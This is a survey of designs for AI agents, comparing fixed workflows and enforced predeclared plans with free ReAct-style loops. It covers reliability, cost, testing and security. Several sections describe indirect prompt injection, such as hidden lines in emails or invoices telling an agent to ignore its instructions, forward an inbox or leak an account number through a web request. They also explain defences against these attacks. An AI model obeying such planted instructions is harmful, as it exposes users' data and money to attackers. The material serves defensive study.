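# The autonomy cost of constraining AI agents to predeclared action plans

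## What fixed workflows, agent loops and declared plans are

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model (LLM), carries out a task by taking actions in other systems, such as searching the web, running code, editing files, sending messages or moving money. The model acts by calling functions, known as tools, that developers provide. Developers can write the sequence of actions before anyone uses the system, have the model write it for each task before the first action, or let the model choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Fixing the sequence early makes an agent easier to check, test and secure, but leaves it with the wrong steps when the task turns out differently than expected.

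Researchers and companies do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion back to the 1970s and compare two current definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic also requires the model to direct its own process and keep control over how it does the task. A system that runs a fixed script unsupervised could therefore be an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

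### The agent loop

Agents in Anthropic's sense typically run in a loop. The usual name for the pattern, ReAct, joins "reasoning" and "acting" and comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues' *ReAct* (2022). One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model reads the user's request together with a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It writes a thought, a note in ordinary language about what to do next. The thought changes nothing outside the model's own text.
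3. It names an action, such as a search for an encyclopedia entry.
4. The surrounding software runs the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the record.
5. The model reads the longer record and begins again, until it picks the action that ends the task.

Yao and colleagues compare this to cooking. A cook who finds no salt can use soy sauce instead, because they choose the seasoning after learning that the salt is missing. In their notation, the agent at time t chooses its action aₜ based on the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an earlier action. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still defines an agent in nearly the same way, as something that chooses each action based on the whole history of the interaction.

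With only one or two worked examples in the prompt, ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. However, the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The reason for ReAct's strong performance is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to worked examples that closely resembled the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. This criticism concerns how to prompt the models of the time. It does not affect the feature that matters when comparing ReAct with plans, which is that any result can change the next action.

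### Fixed workflows and predeclared plans

Much of today's vocabulary comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It divides what it calls agentic systems into workflows and agents. Workflows are "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined ...", while in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The developer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title, welcomed the guide for giving a clear definition and keeping to it, which in his experience few people who talk about agents do.

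In a fixed workflow, the model works within each step, but a developer has specified every path between the steps. For example, a model might write an outline, a program might check it, and the model might then write the document. Another workflow might sort customer messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and handle each type with a separate process. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictability, and agents for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It generally advises starting with the simplest approach that works, which for many applications is a single well-prepared call to a model.

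The two groups are not sharply separated. The guide's workflows include a design in which a central model breaks the task into subtasks that no developer defined and hands them to other models. This is close to a predeclared plan, which is a list or program of actions for one task. A model usually writes the plan from the user's request, and the whole plan is written before the agent acts.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) calls this arrangement plan-then-execute and describes its two main parts. A planner, normally a strong model, reads the request and writes the steps as a numbered list, a structured data file or a dependency graph. An executor, which can be a smaller model or a few lines of ordinary code, then takes one step at a time and calls the tool it needs.

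*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as an ordered sequence of steps (e₁, …, e_T), or more generally a graph, where each step e is an action with its inputs and outputs. For the request "summarize the most recent email from Alice and draft a reply", the plan is to fetch the email, summarize it, and draft the reply from the summary. The planner can write this plan without seeing the email, since each step can refer to the output of the one before. The choice of actions in a predeclared plan therefore depends on the request alone, and only the data passing through them comes from the world, whereas each action in an agent loop depends on everything observed up to that point.

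A plan that a developer only places in the model's prompt is advisory, and the model may depart from it. A plan is enforced when software outside the model blocks any action that is not in the plan. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same distinction for human approvals and recommends system-level controls over prompt instructions, which a model may bypass or "forget".

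The software that does this enforcing is part of the scaffold, or harness, which is everything around the model that gives it tools, memory and control flow. The same model can run in a rigid scaffold or a loose one, so how freely an agent acts depends on the scaffold as well as the model. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* scores an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, without running the agent.

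### A scale of designs

These designs lie on a scale, from the one that leaves the model least to decide to the one that leaves it most. Two tasks show the difference: "pay this bill", where the bill is a file on the user's computer, and "run the tests and fix what fails", a common request to a coding agent. (Software tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as intended.)

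| Design | Who sets the steps, and when | "Pay this bill" | "Run the tests and fix what fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-written pipeline | A developer, before anyone uses the system | Works if the developer foresaw bill-paying | Runs the tests and makes a set number of repair attempts |
| Enforced plan | A model, from the request, before the first action | Read the file, send the money | Can order a repair, but cannot specify which one |
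| Plan with branches | The same, with "if this, then that" conditions | Adds a case for a missing file | Covers the failures that the planner foresaw |
| Plan with replanning | A model, which revises the remaining steps as results arrive | Same two steps, with changes only after a surprise | Writes new steps after each failure |
| Free loop | A model, one step at a time | Same two actions, chosen singly | Reads, patches and reruns until the tests pass or a limit stops it |

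Paying the bill is a static task, meaning that a planner can plan all of it from the request. The agent doesn't know the amount yet, but the plan can refer to it as whatever amount the file contains. Every design on the scale can do this task, and the agent loop's freedom gives no advantage unless something unexpected turns up, such as a file containing only a link to a payment page.

Fixing the tests is a dynamic task, meaning that some of its steps only become known along the way. In Xiang and colleagues' example, one failure may come from an off-by-one error in a boundary check, and another from a timing conflict that requires restructuring part of the program. Each repair also changes what the next failure looks like, so nobody can write down the particular edits before the first test has run.

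How much a plan constrains an agent depends on how detailed its steps are. A coarse plan still works when something unexpected happens because it leaves many decisions open. In the plan "run the tests, read the log, patch the code, run them again", for example, the agent makes most of the decisions during the step "patch the code". Del Rosario and colleagues describe a hybrid of this sort, in which the plan fixes the broad stages and a ReAct loop works freely within each one.

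Branches help with problems the planner anticipated. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, an agent must fetch last week's sales from a billing service, but the address in its plan is no longer in use. A branch such as "if the call fails, look up the current documentation" would let the agent recover. Debugging involves too many possible errors to write a branch for each. Branches also let outside data determine which path the agent takes, so an attacker who controls the data may be able to choose the path.

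Replanning lets the planner change the remaining steps based on what earlier steps returned, so the initial plan does not have to foresee everything. But it also lets outside text influence the plan itself, not just the data that passes through it.

### Two senses of autonomy

People use "autonomy" for two properties that this scale makes easy to confuse. Discretion is how much the agent itself decides which actions to take, and it increases from the top of the table to the bottom. Independence from approval is how much the agent can do without a person confirming its actions, and a design's position in the table does not determine it.

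*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long-standing practice of grading automation by the human's role to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) apply it to AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and give the user five possible roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability, so an agent whose only tool is a calculator ranks as highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with no supervision.

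Other definitions cover both properties. Under IMDA's definition, an agent's autonomy depends on the level of human involvement and on whether its instructions prescribe a detailed procedure or leave matters to its judgment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the word in what it calls an informal sense, to mean independence from both human direction and human oversight.

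An agent can choose its own steps and still need a person's approval to carry them out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way by default, asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The agent's independence from approval therefore grew with users' experience, although its design let it choose its own steps from the start. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions to watching for problems. These figures cover one product, used mostly for programming, where mistakes are comparatively easy to spot.

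A constraint can leave an agent less freedom to use its own judgment but let it do more without human approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy, tracks the labels as the agent works, and uses them to block disallowed actions. A person does not need to confirm actions that the software has established are safe. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, a basic version of information-flow control cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks. The study involved no real users; it counted the actions that would have needed a person's approval and assumed that the person would agree. Enforced plans can reduce approvals in the same way, since a user who has approved a plan once and trusts the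 software to hold the agent to it has less reason to approve every step.

### Capability, controllability and prompt injection

Judging what an agent loses under a constraint requires a measure of what it can do. Capability here belongs to the whole system, model and scaffold together, and has three components: how often the agent completes its task correctly, how much that costs, and how long it takes. A constraint can improve one component while worsening another. For example, a fixed plan can succeed less often but cost less to run. A ReAct agent calls its model before every action, and over a long task the calls add up. Del Rosario and colleagues note that a plan-then-execute agent may call its expensive model only once and leave the rest to cheaper components.

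Controllability is how far people can predict, restrict, check and stop what an agent does. A plan most clearly helps with prediction, because it lists the actions before the agent takes them. It can also help restrict the agent. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step requires, so that an agent doing a calculation cannot send email. A person or a program can check the plan beforehand, or check logs afterwards. Loops allow some checking too. Yao and colleagues point out that people can read a ReAct agent's written thoughts, and even edit them to correct its course. Stopping an agent does not require a plan, and Anthropic mentions a maximum number of turns as a common safeguard for loops.

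Much of the interest in plans comes from a security problem called prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and may mistake one for the other. A malicious user can type a harmful instruction directly, but the main worry for agents is indirect injection, in which an attacker hides the instruction in something the agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or a PDF. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the user's chat history to an outside address. An agent in a free loop reads that line just before choosing its next action and may obey it, whereas an agent under an enforced plan cannot, because sending the chat history is not in the plan. The attacker can still corrupt the data that the planned steps handle, so an agent could follow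 its plan correctly and still pay the wrong amount on a tampered bill.

### Three views on how far to constrain agents

Some people think developers should fix an agent's actions in advance wherever they can. Del Rosario and colleagues lean this way for fields like finance, where firms need reliable behaviour that they can audit, though they also want other safeguards around the plan and allow for replanning. Opponents would let the model choose each step, because they think much useful work is more like the failing tests example than the bill example. Software engineering, for example, accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API in early 2026. A third camp would leave the steps open but constrain the agent with a policy, which is a rule about which actions or data flows are allowed whatever plan the agent follows.

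The disagreement is largely about facts: how much a fixed plan reduces task success, on which tasks, and whether better models shrink that loss by writing better plans or increase it by making better use of freedom. It also depends on how much control a plan provides once its steps are coarse enough to be useful. If the loss is real, one can ask whether it amounts to an "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe compared with building an equally capable one without that care. If safer designs are at a disadvantage, competition may push laboratories and firms toward looser ones, whatever they think of the risks.

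## The case for fixing the actions in advance

Supporters of fixing the actions in advance point out that language models cannot reliably tell instructions from data, which is what makes prompt injection possible. Detection software and extra training make attacks harder but don't rule them out. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, recommends assuming that an attacker who gets any text in front of a model controls everything it does next, including its tool calls. On that assumption, the actions should be chosen before the model reads anything an attacker could have written.

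Fixing the actions in advance also helps where there are no attackers, because engineers can test, price, audit and approve a known sequence of steps much as they do other software. This is far harder when a model makes up the sequence as it goes along.

### How a plan keeps out injected instructions

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe a system that applies the idea strictly. Suppose a user asks it to pay an invoice from a supplier called Acme:

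1. A planning model reads the request and a description of each available tool. It may also see descriptions of results saved from earlier requests, but not the results themselves.
2. It writes the complete plan as a short program. Besides calling tools, the program can branch, loop, and pass text to a second model that has no tools.
3. Software checks that the plan is well formed before anything runs.
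4. An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, runs the plan. It fills in values, such as the amount due, as the tools return them, but it cannot add, remove or reorder steps.
5. If a step fails, the run ends with an error. The planner gets no second try, because showing it what went wrong would give outside text a way into the plan.

If the invoice contains a hidden line telling the agent to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the interpreter has no forwarding step to run. The second model, which reads the invoice to find the amount, might follow the hidden instruction, but without tools it can only return a wrong answer. The defence therefore works even if the attack succeeds on every model that reads the invoice. Del Rosario and colleagues see this as the main advantage over telling a model to ignore malicious instructions.

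An attacker can tamper with values without hiding an instruction. The invoice in Girrens and Wang's example also contains the attacker's account number, and an agent following a correct plan will send the payment to that account.

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent call a tool the user's request doesn't need from attacks that make it call the right tool with the wrong inputs. An enforced plan blocks all unplanned tool calls, but it protects only the inputs that the planner wrote. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a plan that reads the calendar and then emails the result to an address written into the plan. An attacker who plants text in the calendar can change the body of the email but not its recipient. With the Acme invoice, both the account number and the amount come from the document,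 so an attacker can change either.

Girrens and Wang tested a version of their system that relied on the plan alone, with no further checks on the data. Only four of 949 attacks on AgentDojo tasks succeeded, all against the same banking task. About a fifth of runs ended before executing a plan, which also kept attacks from succeeding. The attacks used planted instructions, which a plan is best at stopping, so the result provides little evidence about tampered values.

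The protection also depends on holding every part of the agent to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent looks up her account number and then summarizes an email for her. The plan has no step that opens a web page, but the model writing the summary still has a tool for opening one. The email contains an instruction to open an address on the attacker's site with Alice's account number in it. The model follows the instruction, which sends the number to the attacker.

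Dongol's remedy is to permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could use as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. A computer-checked proof shows that the attacker then learns nothing from injections beyond what the same plan would have revealed with a model that ignored them. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and covers what the attacker receives but not when it arrives. The remedy rules out some tasks, since an agent that loses its email tool on reading a message cannot reply to it. Dongol also leaves open whether the planner's plan was good.

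### What the design patterns give up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their six designs on the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They acknowledge that the designs achieve this by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison called this an unpopular trade-off, but thought accepting it made the paper more credible. Three of the designs (action-selector, plan-then-execute and code-then-execute) fix the actions before the agent reads outside data.

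The action-selector is the strictest design. The model matches the user's request to actions on a list that developers wrote, and never sees what those actions return. A shop's chatbot might be able to do little more than fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password settings. Because the model never reads outside data, that data can't mislead it, but developers have to foresee every kind of request. The design works less well for an assistant that manages computer files. If a user asks for all tax-related PDFs in one folder, someone must already have written a command for that, and the model can't help by judging which files concern tax.

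Plan-then-execute lets the model combine tools in sequences that no developer wrote, but the agent cannot choose a tool based on an earlier result. An agent that answers questions from a database can write a query and chart the results, but it cannot write a better query if the results fail to answer the question. Security also depends on how much the planned tools can do. If the file assistant's plan allows general commands for finding and moving files, a planted instruction could make the assistant find sensitive files and put them on a public drive without departing from the plan.

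Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a program, which can repeat steps and pass text to models that have no tools. This helps with requests such as "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", where the planner doesn't know how many emails the agent will need to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little usefulness under either kind of plan, because outside text should rarely determine what such an assistant does. But a malicious email could still alter the values in the program, for instance by causing the assistant's reply to carry private information in invisible characters.

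"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" applies plan-then-execute or code-then-execute in only four of its ten case studies, none of them software engineering. In the safest design it proposes for a coding agent, the agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code and documentation, with method names limited to 30 characters, for example. The agent has to work without the explanations and examples that programmers normally use. Willison was not sure that even this was safe, and imagined an attacker naming a method run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance(), which refers to a command that deletes files.

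### The engineering argument

A small failure illustrates the case for predictability. *Building an internal agent*, a blog post by an engineer at the company Imprint, describes a chat channel where colleagues posted proposed code changes for review. People often forgot to mark changes as merged, so the engineer asked a model to read the last ten messages, look up the status of each change, and add a "merged" symbol where appropriate. This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked changes that were still waiting, and then nobody reviewed them. Colleagues could no longer rely on the symbol, so the automation had not solved the problem.

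Imprint then added a setting that lets a script control the workflow instead of the model. The script has the same tools and can call a model when needed, and engineers review it like any other code. The company still starts every workflow with a model in control and switches to a script only when the model proves too slow or unreliable. An AI coding tool can almost always convert the workflow in one attempt. The post gives no error rates. Its author expects to keep using models narrowly even as they improve.

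*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model controlling its own steps follows a rule in its prompt only some of the time, because it samples each choice from a probability distribution, whereas a program applies the rule every time. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a model chose correctly 99% of the time at each of 20 steps, and the errors were independent, about 18% of runs would contain at least one wrong choice. This figure somewhat overstates the risk of failure for agent loops, which can notice and correct mistakes.

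Deterministic code can still take the wrong branch if a model gives it the wrong information. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines an invoice-processing workflow in which a model extracts the amount and the vendor's name, and fixed steps then use them to route the invoice and update a database. A misread amount can send an invoice down the wrong path. The workflow guards against this by checking for duplicates, matching details against existing records, and referring some invoices to a person.

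Removing the model entirely is often impractical. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that plain pattern-matching code extracted 20% of key invoice fields correctly, compared with 80% when fixed code called a model to read them.

With a fixed workflow, developers know where to look for such errors. Trooskens and colleagues give the example of a health insurer deciding whether to cover a drug. A model extracts a few facts from the patient's chart, and the software sends implausible blood-sugar readings to a person. Ordinary code then approves patients with type 2 diabetes, and also those with a body mass index of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed. It rejects everyone else. When a decision looks wrong, a reviewer can check the extracted facts and the coverage rule separately.

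Fixing the actions in advance helps auditors less than supporters sometimes suggest, because free agents can keep complete records too. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that handles network faults at Microsoft Azure and logs every run in full, whether a model or fixed code is in control. However, an auditor can reproduce all the runs of a fixed workflow but only about half those of a free agent.

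A fixed sequence helps most with testing. Nobody can list every series of actions a flexible agent might take (*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, 2026), so testing before release cannot cover them all. Developers can run a fixed workflow on many inputs before anyone relies on it, but they need to know the right answers. Trooskens and colleagues had a model write programs for 400 function-calling tasks. All the programs passed the security and syntax checks and ran without errors, but 16 returned wrong values. Only comparing the outputs with known correct ones revealed these errors.

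Fixed workflows are also cheaper and easier to price. In the same experiment, generating a program used 9,600 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers charge for. Running the program used none, while asking a model directly used 552 tokens each time. After about 17 runs, the program had used fewer tokens in total, and over 1,000 runs it used 57 times fewer. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) compared the two kinds of control directly. Fixed control used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens with similar accuracy and steadier worst cases, although model control more often produced programs that passed every test.

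### Whether a model's plan deserves the same trust

Most of these engineering advantages come from reusing the same steps. A developer-written workflow has usually run on many inputs, and people have corrected the faults they found. A plan that a model writes for one request first runs on the real task, with no known right answer to test it against. If the user never repeats the task, the plan runs only once, while the programs in Trooskens and colleagues' experiment took 17 runs to become cheaper.

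When a model writes the plan, the choice of steps still depends partly on chance. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) notes that one planner can write different plans for the same programming problem, with different results, so it averages over three plans per problem. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), researchers generated a research plan 30 times from the same document. Nearly all the plans included the same general kinds of analysis, but the specific algorithms varied.

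People notice this variation when it causes failures. In *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of people planning tasks for a robot, six participants reported that similar prompts led to different plans. One succeeded on the first trial and failed on the next two with what they described as the same prompts. With a predeclared plan, the agent makes its random choices once, before any action, whereas in a loop it makes them throughout the task. Someone then has a chance to catch a bad choice before the agent acts on it, but declaring the plan in advance doesn't improve the choices themselves.

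Two models given the same request may disagree about harmless details. Gong and Deng had an isolated planner list the permitted actions, then blocked any agent action that did not match the list exactly. This stopped every attack in their tests, but it also blocked 27% of harmless cases in one group of tests and 38% in another. Sometimes the mismatch was as trivial as "last_week" against "lastweek". Adding a model to judge whether mismatched inputs still fit the user's intent cut the wrongful blocks to about 1% and 3%. However, that model also reads the agent's reasoning, which an attacker's text may have influenced, so this part of the defence no longer relies on a fixed rule.

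An expert can review a developer's workflow once for all later runs, but each new plan from a model needs its own review, often by a user with less time and expertise. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI assistant on simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix some mistakes, but it did not help them judge when to trust the assistant, possibly because its faulty plans looked plausible. In some tasks, their involvement made the plan worse.

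Experts take shortcuts too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers often judged an agent's code by how good its plan looked, assuming the agent had followed it. Enforcing the plan would make that assumption true for the listed actions, but it wouldn't guarantee good code. For high-risk fields, Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an expert validate the whole plan before execution, which takes back some of the time that automation saves.

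These objections weaken the engineering argument more than the security argument. A fixed plan blocks injected actions as long as no attacker influenced it, even if the plan is mediocre. Reliability requires the plan to be right, which neither isolating the planner nor enforcing its plan ensures.

Malik's system at Azure shows one way to extend more trust to steps written by a model. When a new kind of network fault appears, an agent investigates freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. Software records the successful steps and turns them into a template. After at least ten successful runs with no safety violations, at least 90% of which used the same sequence of actions, the system can lock the steps and use a model only to interpret information. After 50 more successful runs, further tests and a human review of the logic, it can remove the model entirely. The system grants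 autonomy to each procedure based on that procedure's record, and in Malik's account a more capable model does not automatically get more autonomy.

Over eight months, the share of runs handled by fixed code rose from zero to about 45%, while agents still controlled about a quarter. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. These results come from one organization in a field where the same faults recur, and there was no controlled comparison.

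Even a proven workflow can fail when its environment changes. At Azure, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed procedure could no longer parse it. The system went back to using a model to interpret the new format, and returned to fixed code only after a series of clean runs.

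## The case for letting the model choose each step

Opponents of fixed steps expect cases like the firmware update at Azure to be common. Agents keep learning things during a task that nobody knew at the start, and an agent with fixed steps can't act on them. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* says agents differ from workflows because they can adapt to feedback and intermediate results and recover from errors.

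### What a plan cannot take into account

Li and colleagues call an agent open-loop if it chooses its whole sequence of actions from its first observation, and closed-loop if it also uses what it observes later.

In principle, the best closed-loop strategy is at least as good as the best fixed plan, because a closed-loop agent could ignore every later observation and carry out that plan. It is better whenever some result ought to change a later action. But this comparison is between ideal strategies, and real models sometimes use information badly. Extra text can distract a model or contain an injected instruction, in which case an agent that saw less would have done better.

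*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) gives three reasons why fixed plans fail: the plan may be wrong from the start, a step may fail even though the plan is right, and the surroundings may change. Software agents have the same problems when a planner misreads a request, a web service stops responding, or a colleague edits a file halfway through the task. Del Rosario and colleagues support planning, but they also call a static, one-shot plan "inherently brittle" because it assumes that tools always work, data always arrives in the expected format, and the planner's initial assumptions stay true.

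*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that reliability on long tasks comes from feedback. It treats the model as open-loop because the model can correct course only through the results the scaffold returns. This supports using feedback, but leaves open whether a model or a program should decide how to respond to it.

### How surprises add up over a long task

Suppose each step of a task has a 5% chance of returning something that contradicts the plan, such as a missing file or a customer with two accounts. Suppose also that an agent with a rigid plan fails at the first contradiction, while an agent that chooses each step in a loop recovers from four out of five. The rigid agent then has a 5% chance of failing at each step, and the looping agent has a 1% chance. In general, if p is the chance of a contradiction at each step and r is the share of contradictions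 the looping agent recovers from, the rigid agent completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and the looping agent with probability (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Rigid plan | Loop that recovers from four in five surprises | Same loop, with a 1% chance per step of a fatal mistake of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 94% |
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 87% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 67% |

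The loop's advantage is 11 percentage points on a 3-step task and 46 on a 20-step task, so the argument is strongest for long tasks. The last column accounts for mistakes the model can make when it chooses its own steps. If the loop made fatal mistakes of its own on about 4% of steps, it would do no better than the rigid plan at any length.

The rates are illustrative, and the calculation assumes surprises are independent. In practice they often cluster, because one redesigned website can disrupt several steps. Suppose half of all tasks contain no surprises and the other half have a 10% chance of one at each step. The average is still 5%, but the rigid plan now completes 56% of 20-step tasks and the loop completes 83%, ignoring the loop's own mistakes. Clustering reduces the loop's advantage from 46 to 27 percentage points.

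The calculation also assumes a fixed recovery rate. A loop that recovered from only two in five surprises would complete 54% of 20-step tasks. Recovery may become harder as a task goes on, because the model has to find what matters in a longer record. Some surprises come too late to fix, for example when the agent discovers that it has already paid the wrong person.

An agent can make a plan less rigid by replanning. Most of the robot systems in *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* replan either after every action or only when an action fails. Replanning only on failure takes fewer model calls, but something has to signal the failure. If a search for a customer returns a different person with the same name, no step fails, and the agent continues with the wrong account. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a design that calls a replanning model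 after every step to decide whether to continue, write a new plan or finish. This design comes close to an agent loop in flexibility and number of model calls.

### Why branches only partly solve the problem

The number of possible combinations makes it hard for a planner to write a response to each likely surprise in advance, as supporters of plans might propose. If each of 7 steps has 3 possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different continuation, the plan has 3⁷ = 2,187 paths. With 20 steps it has about 3.5 billion. An agent loop only has to deal with the path that occurs, so it makes 7 choices in a 7-step task.

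These figures are a worst case. If the agent can handle a missing file by asking the user for it and then continuing as before, the branches rejoin, and 21 short instructions cover all seven steps. Branches therefore work well when a problem affects only the step where it occurs, but they multiply when an early result changes what the agent should do much later, as in an investigation or in the failing-tests example.

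Letting the model choose each step saves people from writing out 2,187 paths. But the agent could still take any of those paths, so some of the difficulty moves from writing the plan to testing the agent.

### A research agent that outgrew its coded steps

Engineers working on AgentX-Model, a system that researches recommendation models, first tried coded branches. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent reads papers and earlier results and proposes an experiment, and another writes the code, trains the model and measures how well it works.

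The engineers originally set the order in which the proposing agent read its sources, checked its draft and repaired it. New papers and starting models often required another coded branch to decide what to read or repair, so the engineers let the agent make those decisions in its loop. Software outside the model still controls permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery of finished proposals, and a separate reviewing agent must approve each proposal.

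One of the system's investigations depended heavily on an intermediate result. A new model ranked items better than the one it was meant to improve on, but its predictions were biased. The agent suspected that training did not penalize this bias enough, and tried a penalty ten times as large. The model's internal correction hardly changed, so the agent calculated a correction from the training data instead, which reduced the error by about 23% in two runs. An agent that had planned the whole investigation in advance might have increased the penalty again.

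The freer agent could also keep reading without settling on a proposal, retain more text than it needed, or reopen a broad investigation because of a small comment from the reviewer. The engineers restored some structure, so the agent now has to submit a complete proposal first and then address the issue that prevents its approval.

Over about 25 days, 560 of 636 completed experiments beat the model the business had specified as the baseline. That count overstates the progress, because many experiments started from a version already better than the baseline. Among 77 follow-up experiments with complete records, only 7 beat every earlier version they had built on. Yang and colleagues did not compare the coded sequence with the loop, so their account explains why the engineers switched but not how much the switch helped.

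There is also little evidence that the agents generally improved their work by responding to results. Of 189 experiments with several measured rounds, 59% scored higher in a later round than in the first, but chance variation alone would produce this at least half the time. In 48% of the experiments, the last round scored worse than an earlier one, so the system keeps the code from both the best round and the latest.

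The engineers left one decision to fixed rules, which still set the next type of experiment by rotating through the options. Yang and colleagues replayed past experiments with more adaptive ways of making that choice and found no consistent gain.

### The 2025 dispute over workflow graphs

In April 2025, developers argued publicly about whether to write out an agent's branches in advance. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* had criticized frameworks in which developers define every branch, loop and condition beforehand as a graph, arguing that these graphs become cumbersome as workflows grow more dynamic. It recommended OpenAI's own toolkit, the Agents SDK, as more flexible.

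The guide's main example was payment fraud. A traditional rules engine works through a checklist, while an agent can act more like an experienced investigator, weighing the context and noticing suspicious activity even when it breaks no clear rule. OpenAI recommended agents for work that involves nuanced judgment, rules that have become too complicated to maintain, or a lot of free text. It acknowledged that a deterministic solution may be enough for other work.

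Harrison Chase's company, LangChain, makes LangGraph, a graph-based framework. In *How to think about agent frameworks*, Chase (2025) replied that OpenAI's guide had confused how developers write down a system's control flow with who chooses its steps. A graph can consist of one node that calls a model and another that runs whichever tool the model picks, with an arrow leading back to the first. The developer declares the whole graph in advance, but the model still chooses every action. OpenAI's complaint therefore applies only to graphs that spell out the task's steps.

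Chase agreed that very dynamic tasks call for agents. But he warned that more agentic systems are less predictable, and that some applications need predictability for regulatory reasons or to keep users' trust. He expected a simple loop to be enough mainly where a model had been trained on many similar tasks, as with programming. He thought most business tasks were too specific for this, since companies such as Airbnb and Klarna each handle customer support in their own way.

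*In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph*, from the newsletter Latent Space, gave a stronger argument for loops than OpenAI's guide had. It pointed out that engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning workflows that the next model made obsolete. It cited OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that plans and carries out research with very little workflow engineering. Chase had used the same example, but attributed its success to training on that specific task. In *On Agent Frameworks and Agent Observability*, Chase (2026) later wrote that the best way to build agents changes as models improve, and that LangChain had by then built three generations of frameworks.

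OpenAI and LangChain were both promoting their own tools. So was Sam Bhagwat, who founded a third framework company, Mastra. He disliked graphs for a different reason, which was that everyone on a team has to learn a new way of writing code. In *Agents vs Workflows*, Bhagwat (2025) suggested giving an agent freedom first and adding structure where it goes wrong. For example, if an application misses symptoms in a long medical document, developers could replace one broad model call with a separate call for each symptom. Bhagwat gave no measurements of the effect. Imprint also starts with freedom and adds structure later, whereas the AgentX engineers started with coded steps.

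Other objections concern how loops fail. Hu (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, argues that nothing in the structure of an agent loop makes the model run the tests after changing the code rather than before. The model may also retry a failed step indefinitely, or revise its plan without keeping the old version, so no one can later establish which plan led to which action. Hu proposes a fixed graph in which software first retries a failed step, then attempts a local repair, and only then allows a new plan, which it saves as a separate version. Independent steps could run at the same time, so a bug fix that takes a loop 11 turns might take 6 rounds if the planner identified the dependencies correctly.

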